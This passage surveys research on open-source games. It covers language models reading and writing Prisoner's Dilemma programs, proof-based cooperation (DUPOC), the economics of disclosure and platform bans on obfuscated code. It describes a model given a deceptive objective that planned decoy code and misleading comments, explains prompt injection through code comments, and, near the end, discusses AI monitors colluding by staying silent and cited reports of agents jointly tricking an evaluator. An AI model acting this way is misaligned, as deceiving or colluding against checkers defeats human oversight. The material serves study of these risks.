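A neural network can also be the reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior, using 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma programs from a public library. For each one, the model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

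The researchers also removed the comments and replaced either the class names or all names with meaningless ones:

| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning step by step | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, answering at once | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

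The models therefore did not depend much on helpful names. But replacing names is a very mild form of obfuscation, and nobody had written the programs to fool a reader. Of the 239 programs, 154 used no random numbers, so a reader could have run them for ten rounds and been right every time. Newer models are probably more accurate.

In the next experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Each program could read the other's current source code while playing. Before the next stage, each copy saw its opponent's last program and all earlier results, and could revise its own program.

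The researchers assigned one of three objectives:

- **Payoff maximization:** get the highest score.
- **Cooperative payoff maximization:** get a high score, cooperate whenever possible and do not deceive or harm the opponent.
- **Deceptive payoff maximization:** get the highest score, and mislead the opponent wherever this helps, including through the code's logic or presentation.

The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2 points.

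Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Those with the deceptive objective were the most likely to target a weakness in the opponent's previous program, and only they regularly contained feints. They still did not score much better than their opponents. All three types of model generally did best against cooperative models, which lost only a few points to the other types.

The programs themselves used the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that, the models mostly adapted between stages, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple programs similar to tit for tat.

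In one Coin Game match, a model with the deceptive objective noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to use a decoy function, harmless-sounding names and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The final program predicts the opponent's step in a loop that is easy to find, and it contains neither the decoy nor the comment. The instructions had forbidden comments. The example shows that the model could plan a deception, but it hardly tests whether one would fool a reader.

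Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write players that cooperate with similar code. Pairs of these players cooperated in 85.5% of moves, although the model had written each one separately. The prompt suggested rules of thumb, such as cooperating if the opponent's code is shorter than five lines. A player following that rule would cooperate with a one-line program that always defects.

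### Why a model's judgement is not a proof

A language model also reads parts of a file that have no effect when the program runs. An ordinary analyzer skips a comment such as "an audit has proved that this program always cooperates", but a language model may treat it as true. A comment can also give the model an instruction, such as "report this file as safe", which is called prompt injection.

Removing comments helps, but an author can put the same text in an unused string or a function name. The prediction test above removed helpful hints but didn't add false ones, so its results are weak evidence of how well models resist such text.

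Even without misleading text, no proof guarantees that a language model is right when it answers "this program always cooperates", whereas abstract interpretation has a proof of soundness. The model may write out its reasoning, but that reasoning can skip a case.

Like any unsound analyzer, a neural network that reads ordinary programs accurately can still be fooled by an author who can test drafts against the same model.

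### Letting the model search and a checker decide

A reader can avoid relying on the model's judgement by asking it for a certificate, such as the loop invariant for program Q, and giving that to a small, sound checker. If the model suggests a wrong invariant, the checker rejects it and the model can try again.

Misleading comments then do much less damage. They may keep the model from finding a proof and cause a false refusal, but they can't make the checker accept an invalid proof. The checker must receive the original program and the property directly from the reader, because a model that could rewrite either might prove something irrelevant.

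Researchers are already working on such combinations. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) is about finding loop invariants, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) about proving theorems on seL4, an operating system kernel. Duclaux and colleagues add that a checker's verdicts could be used as rewards to train models to find proofs.

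Program analysis works best when the opponent is an ordinary program. The players in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games were Python functions, so the methods from earlier sections apply to them even though language models wrote them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try formal verification, and they leave open whether machine-checked proofs can show that code written by language models is safe. If the player is itself a large language model, a proof about its billions of weights would be hard to find, and even a correct one could be too long to check.

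## When agents gain by writing analyzable code

A player's author can submit a large language model or a short Python function, which is much easier to analyze. If other players refuse to cooperate with programs they can't analyze, an author who wants to cooperate has a reason to write code those players can analyze.

### How DUPOC rewards readable cooperation

A program facing DUPOC(k) gets 3 points only if it cooperates in a way that DUPOC can prove. As shown earlier, a defector gets 1 point, and a cooperative program that DUPOC can't analyze gets at most 1. Critch and colleagues describe DUPOC as rewarding legible cooperation, and note that opponents written in "spaghetti code" get no reward.

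They add that DUPOC also rewards agents that reward legible cooperation themselves. The precise condition is G-fairness, which Critch defined in 2016. An agent with proof limit k is G-fair if the proof system can prove the following about it:

*If "the opponent cooperates with me" has a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters, then I cooperate.*

G is an increasing function that allows longer proofs about opponents with longer code. Critch proved that any two G-fair agents cooperate, even if their code and limits differ, as long as their limits are high enough and G grows fast enough. If checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, G only has to grow slightly faster than the length of the opponent's code. DUPOC(k) has no such allowance, so strictly speaking the theorem covers a version of DUPOC that allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

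CooperateBot is G-fair too, since it cooperates with everyone. DUPOC therefore gives 3 points both to agents that check their opponents and to agents that never check anything.

Critch and colleagues left open the question of under what conditions a population that contains DUPOCs will evolve into one in which every agent is G-fair.

### Simulated populations

Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations in 2026 that bear on this question, though they don't claim to settle it. They used eight programs: DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four that test their opponent by running it against simple players. Programs met at random, and a program's share of the population grew whenever it earned more than average.

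All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, even though universal defection is also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived every time, and its final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

But most of the final populations were not entirely G-fair. In 985 of them, one survivor was TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. Another of the eight programs, DBot, cooperates with TitForTatBot, and this is easy to prove. But DBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against DBot instead of rewarding its legible cooperation. This made no difference in the final populations because DBot had died out.

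CooperateBot survived in 962 runs. A newly arrived DefectBot could easily exploit a population of only CooperateBots. In a population of DUPOCs, none of the eight programs earns more than DUPOC.

DUPOC does worse when an opponent singles it out. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one of which defects against DUPOC's exact code and cooperates with everyone else, including DefectBot. This raises the defectors' payoffs and lowers DUPOC's, and the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. It returned to 100% after they added two more programs that search for proofs. One of these makes the same moves as DUPOC against the original eight programs, but its code is different, so the troll cooperates with it.

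In these simulations, agents' payoffs aren't reduced for searching for proofs or for writing code that others can analyze. Critch and colleagues had suggested that payoffs account for the resources used in proof search.

### A simple model with costs

The following illustrative model uses invented costs and the same payoffs as before (R = 3 for mutual cooperation and P = 1 for mutual defection).

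Suppose a share g of opponents are gatekeepers, which cooperate only with code they can analyze. The author of a conditional cooperator can make it analyzable at a cost of c. Against a gatekeeper, it then gets R instead of P. Against everyone else, its readability makes no difference. The author gains if

g(R − P) > c.

With R − P = 2 and c = 0.5, writing analyzable code pays if more than a quarter of opponents are gatekeepers.

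Now suppose that running the gate reduces a player's payoff by 0.3 per match, and that players without a gate defect. A gatekeeper also needs analyzable code, or other gatekeepers will refuse it. The gate and the analyzable code together reduce its payoff by 0.8, so it earns 1 + 2g − 0.8 on average, while a defector earns 1. A gatekeeper therefore does better than a defector only if g is above 0.4.

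An author gains from writing analyzable code only if others check it, and from checking only if others write analyzable code. When everyone defects, a single author who starts doing both gets 0.2 instead of 1, so universal defection is stable. If everyone does both, each player gets 2.2, and a player who goes back to defecting gets 1.

Gatekeepers are also threatened by programs with analyzable code that always cooperate and never check. Such a program avoids the payoff lost to checking. Among gatekeepers it earns 2.5, while they earn 2.2, so it spreads. When gatekeepers make up less than 5/8 of a population of these two kinds, a defector earns more than 2.5 and also spreads. If all three kinds compete as in the simulations, the population almost always ends up with only defectors. In the simulations themselves, checking did not reduce payoffs, so CooperateBot and DUPOC could coexist.

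Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot might help. It exploits unconditional cooperators, so it could drive CooperateBots out, leaving defectors with nobody to exploit. But PrudentBot has to find a second proof, so its check takes more computation than DUPOC's. It is also unknown whether two PrudentBots cooperate when proof length is limited.

Certificates take a different approach by moving most of the work from the reader to the author. This raises c but lowers the cost of the gate. In the model, the cost of the gate is players' only reason to stop checking, so certificates can help even if they don't reduce the total cost.

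### When silence counts as bad news

Gatekeepers in the model follow a fixed rule, but economists have studied a similar pressure that arises without one, when readers draw conclusions from silence. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace the idea to 1981 papers by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman.

Suppose sellers have products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally common. Each seller can prove the quality or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers pay the average quality they expect. If everyone stays silent, buyers pay 3, so sellers with quality 4 or 5 do better by disclosing. The remaining products then average 2, so sellers with quality 3 disclose too. The average drops to 1.5, and sellers with quality 2 disclose. Now only sellers with quality 1 are silent, and buyers know it. Economists call this process unraveling.

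If the same happened with code, agents that write cooperative programs would make them analyzable to avoid being grouped with defectors. Readers could then treat a program they can't analyze as a probable defector.

The process can stop if sellers must pay to prove their quality. If proof costs 0.6, sellers with quality 2 stay silent, because they would gain only 0.5 from disclosing. For a program's author, the equivalent is the work of rewriting the program or finding a proof.

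The process also stops early if some honest sellers have no way to disclose. Suppose half the sellers at each quality level can't prove their quality, and buyers can't tell which ones. Sellers with quality 3 or more still disclose if they can, but the products sold without disclosure now average about 2.6, so a seller with quality 1 gets about 2.6 by staying silent.

Hostile authors can hide in the same way. Some honest authors write programs that have no proof of the required property, and some honest companies obfuscate their software to protect it. If readers don't know who could have supplied analyzable code, a result of "unknown" is only weak evidence of bad intentions.

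### Platforms that require readable code

A platform can take away this cover by banning obfuscation for everyone. In *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018), Google announced such a ban for the Chrome Web Store, which then had more than 180,000 browser extensions. The ban applied immediately to new extensions, including any code they fetched from the web. Developers had 90 days to bring existing extensions into compliance, after which Google would remove any that still broke the rule.

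Google reported that over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code. The chance that an obfuscated extension is bad also depends on how many harmless extensions were obfuscated, a figure the announcement doesn't include. For example, if 1% of extensions were bad and 5% of the harmless ones were obfuscated, only about one obfuscated extension in eight would be bad.

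Even then, a ban might be reasonable, because honest developers can easily comply. They usually obfuscate their code just before release, so they still have the readable version. Google argued that they would lose little, since the code runs on the user's machine, where a determined reverse engineer can study it anyway, and obfuscation slows the code down. Developers may still minify their code by removing spaces and comments and shortening names. Minified code takes up less space and is much easier to review than obfuscated code.

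The ban only makes code easier to read, so someone still has to find the harmful parts. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, found that 86% of the store's rule-breaking extensions were extremely similar to ones it had already vetted, yet took months or years to disappear. Antivirus engines detected only 1% of the extensions the store itself had flagged as malware. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, so malware might have been more common without it. But the findings suggest the store could have caught many of these extensions by comparing them with earlier submissions.

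Linux has a stricter gate for eBPF programs, because the verifier must prove each one safe. For a developer who needs eBPF, every relevant reader is a gatekeeper, so g is 1. The 72 changes described earlier, which developers made to safe programs just to satisfy the verifier, show that many will do extra work to make their programs analyzable. They don't show how many developers gave up, since an abandoned program leaves no such record.

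Ethereum stores contracts as bytecode, and authors can choose whether to publish the source code. Websites such as Etherscan compile published source code and check that the result matches the bytecode. Users can refuse to deal with contracts whose source they can't read, which gives honest authors a reason to publish it. But readable code also attracted the victims of the honeypots described earlier, who thought they had found a mistake to exploit, so users who read code without proving anything about it can end up rewarding dishonest authors.

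### What an author can lose by being readable

An opponent can exploit weaknesses in code it can read. For example, an opponent that reads CooperateBot's code can see that it always cooperates, and can safely defect for a payoff of 5. DUPOC's code can be just as readable, but no opponent can exploit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player will lose if its opponent can predict its next move.

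Making code readable can also end cooperation that depended on agents not understanding each other. Two CUPODs both cooperate and get 3 each if they can't analyze each other, but both defect and get 1 each if they can and their proof limits are high enough. Critch and colleagues apply this to organizations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. They advise such organizations to adopt DUPOC-like policies before revealing their inner workings.

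Two such organizations could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. Both would keep to it because their internal policies require them to cooperate once they know the other side will. Critch and colleagues stress that the statement would not be a contract, since nobody would enforce it.

In a negotiation, readable code can reveal how little a player would accept. Suppose two programs must divide $100, and one of them accepts any offer of at least $20. An opponent that reads this will offer $20. If the program instead rejected anything below $50, an opponent that read it would do best to offer $50. But if both programs insist on $60, neither gets anything.

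*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which the reader would use the information to leave the informed player with as little as possible. It finds that in some equilibria the informed player is worse off than if disclosure had been impossible, so having the option to disclose can hurt a player even when disclosure is voluntary.

### Disclosing only to programs that will not misuse it

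DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that programs disclose private information only to opponents that have committed to using it in an agreed way. They illustrate the problem with two countries that may fight over territory, an example given below with some numbers added.

The territory is worth 100, and a war would cost each country 10. Country 2 may be weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A weak Country 2 accepts any share of at least 20, because it can expect 30 − 10 from a war. A strong one accepts no less than 60. Country 1 thinks both cases are equally likely, and makes a single offer:

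- An offer of 60 always avoids war and leaves Country 1 with 40.
- An offer of 20 leaves Country 1 with 80 if Country 2 is weak. If Country 2 is strong, there is a war, from which Country 1 can expect 20. The average is 50.

Country 1 offers 20, so it ends up at war whenever Country 2 is strong. A strong Country 2 could let inspectors confirm its strength, but Country 1 would then offer exactly 60, which is no better for Country 2 than the war. The inspectors would also discover a weak point in Country 2's defenses. Country 1 knows the weak point is in one of two places but not which, and it would lose more from a surprise attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place. After an inspection, Country 1 could attack safely, so Country 2 refuses to let the inspectors in.

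Now suppose each country acts through a program that the other can read. Country 2's program can reveal everything on condition that Country 1's program offers 70 to a strong opponent and leaves the weak point alone. If Country 2 is strong, Country 1 then gets 30 instead of 20, and Country 2 gets 70 instead of 60.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general version of this. Programs that disclose conditionally can sustain every feasible outcome in which each player expects at least the payoff the others could hold that player to. This includes efficient outcomes, which unconditional disclosure can't always achieve. The programs punish anyone who submits a different program and disclose nothing to that player, because a deviator who knew the others' secrets might be able to avoid the punishment.

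Their proof uses programs that recognize each other exactly, like the exact-copy agent, but they also give a more robust version based on ε-grounded FairBot. Each program in this version runs the others to see whether they disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability ε it discloses or cooperates without finishing these checks. If ε is 0.01, a deviator can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game from this.

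An opponent who reads a program's source code may find the secrets in it before any condition on sharing them applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private data in a separate module, so a player can show its strategy code without the data. Another option is to put copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can read each other completely. The copies report only the actions and information that the agents' programs agree to release, and the environment deletes itself if a copy tries to send out anything else.

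The paper presents its scheme as an ideal that today's institutions and AI systems can't reach. Independently trained neural networks may not be able to interpret each other's commitments at all.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Agents often have some information about an opponent whose code they can't read. Duclaux and colleagues therefore repeated their simulations, giving each program the partial information described earlier, a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. The list gave higher probabilities to programs that resembled the real opponent, either in their moves or in the structure of their code.

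Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, depending on the programs' caution, α, which is the total probability of acceptable opponents that they require before cooperating:

| Caution α | Information based on moves | Information based on code |
|---|---|---|
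| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The change at these thresholds is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and information based on moves, every equilibrium at 47% transparency is mutual defection, while at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges, populations cycled between programs, and about a fifth of matches ended in mutual cooperation.

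These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches are too long to find. If those proofs are short enough to find, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

These experiments set one level of transparency for all agents. They therefore show that a population cooperates more when its members know more about each other, but not whether one author gains by writing more readable code than the rest.

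Duclaux and colleagues present their results mainly as a warning. Some AI safety methods rely on one agent to check another and report misconduct. Two agents that check each other may face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperation" means staying silent: both do best if neither reports the other, although each is tempted to report. More transparency between the agents therefore makes collusion easier. The paper also cites reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, including some agents that ended their own runs to get information for others.

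The people who oversee such agents want to read the agents' code without letting the agents read each other's. Hiding the source code may not be enough, since two agents built on the same model already have some information about each other. In simulations of the least cautious programs in the table, 7% of the identifying information was enough for full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same effect in the most capable language models, but their experiments used only small programs.
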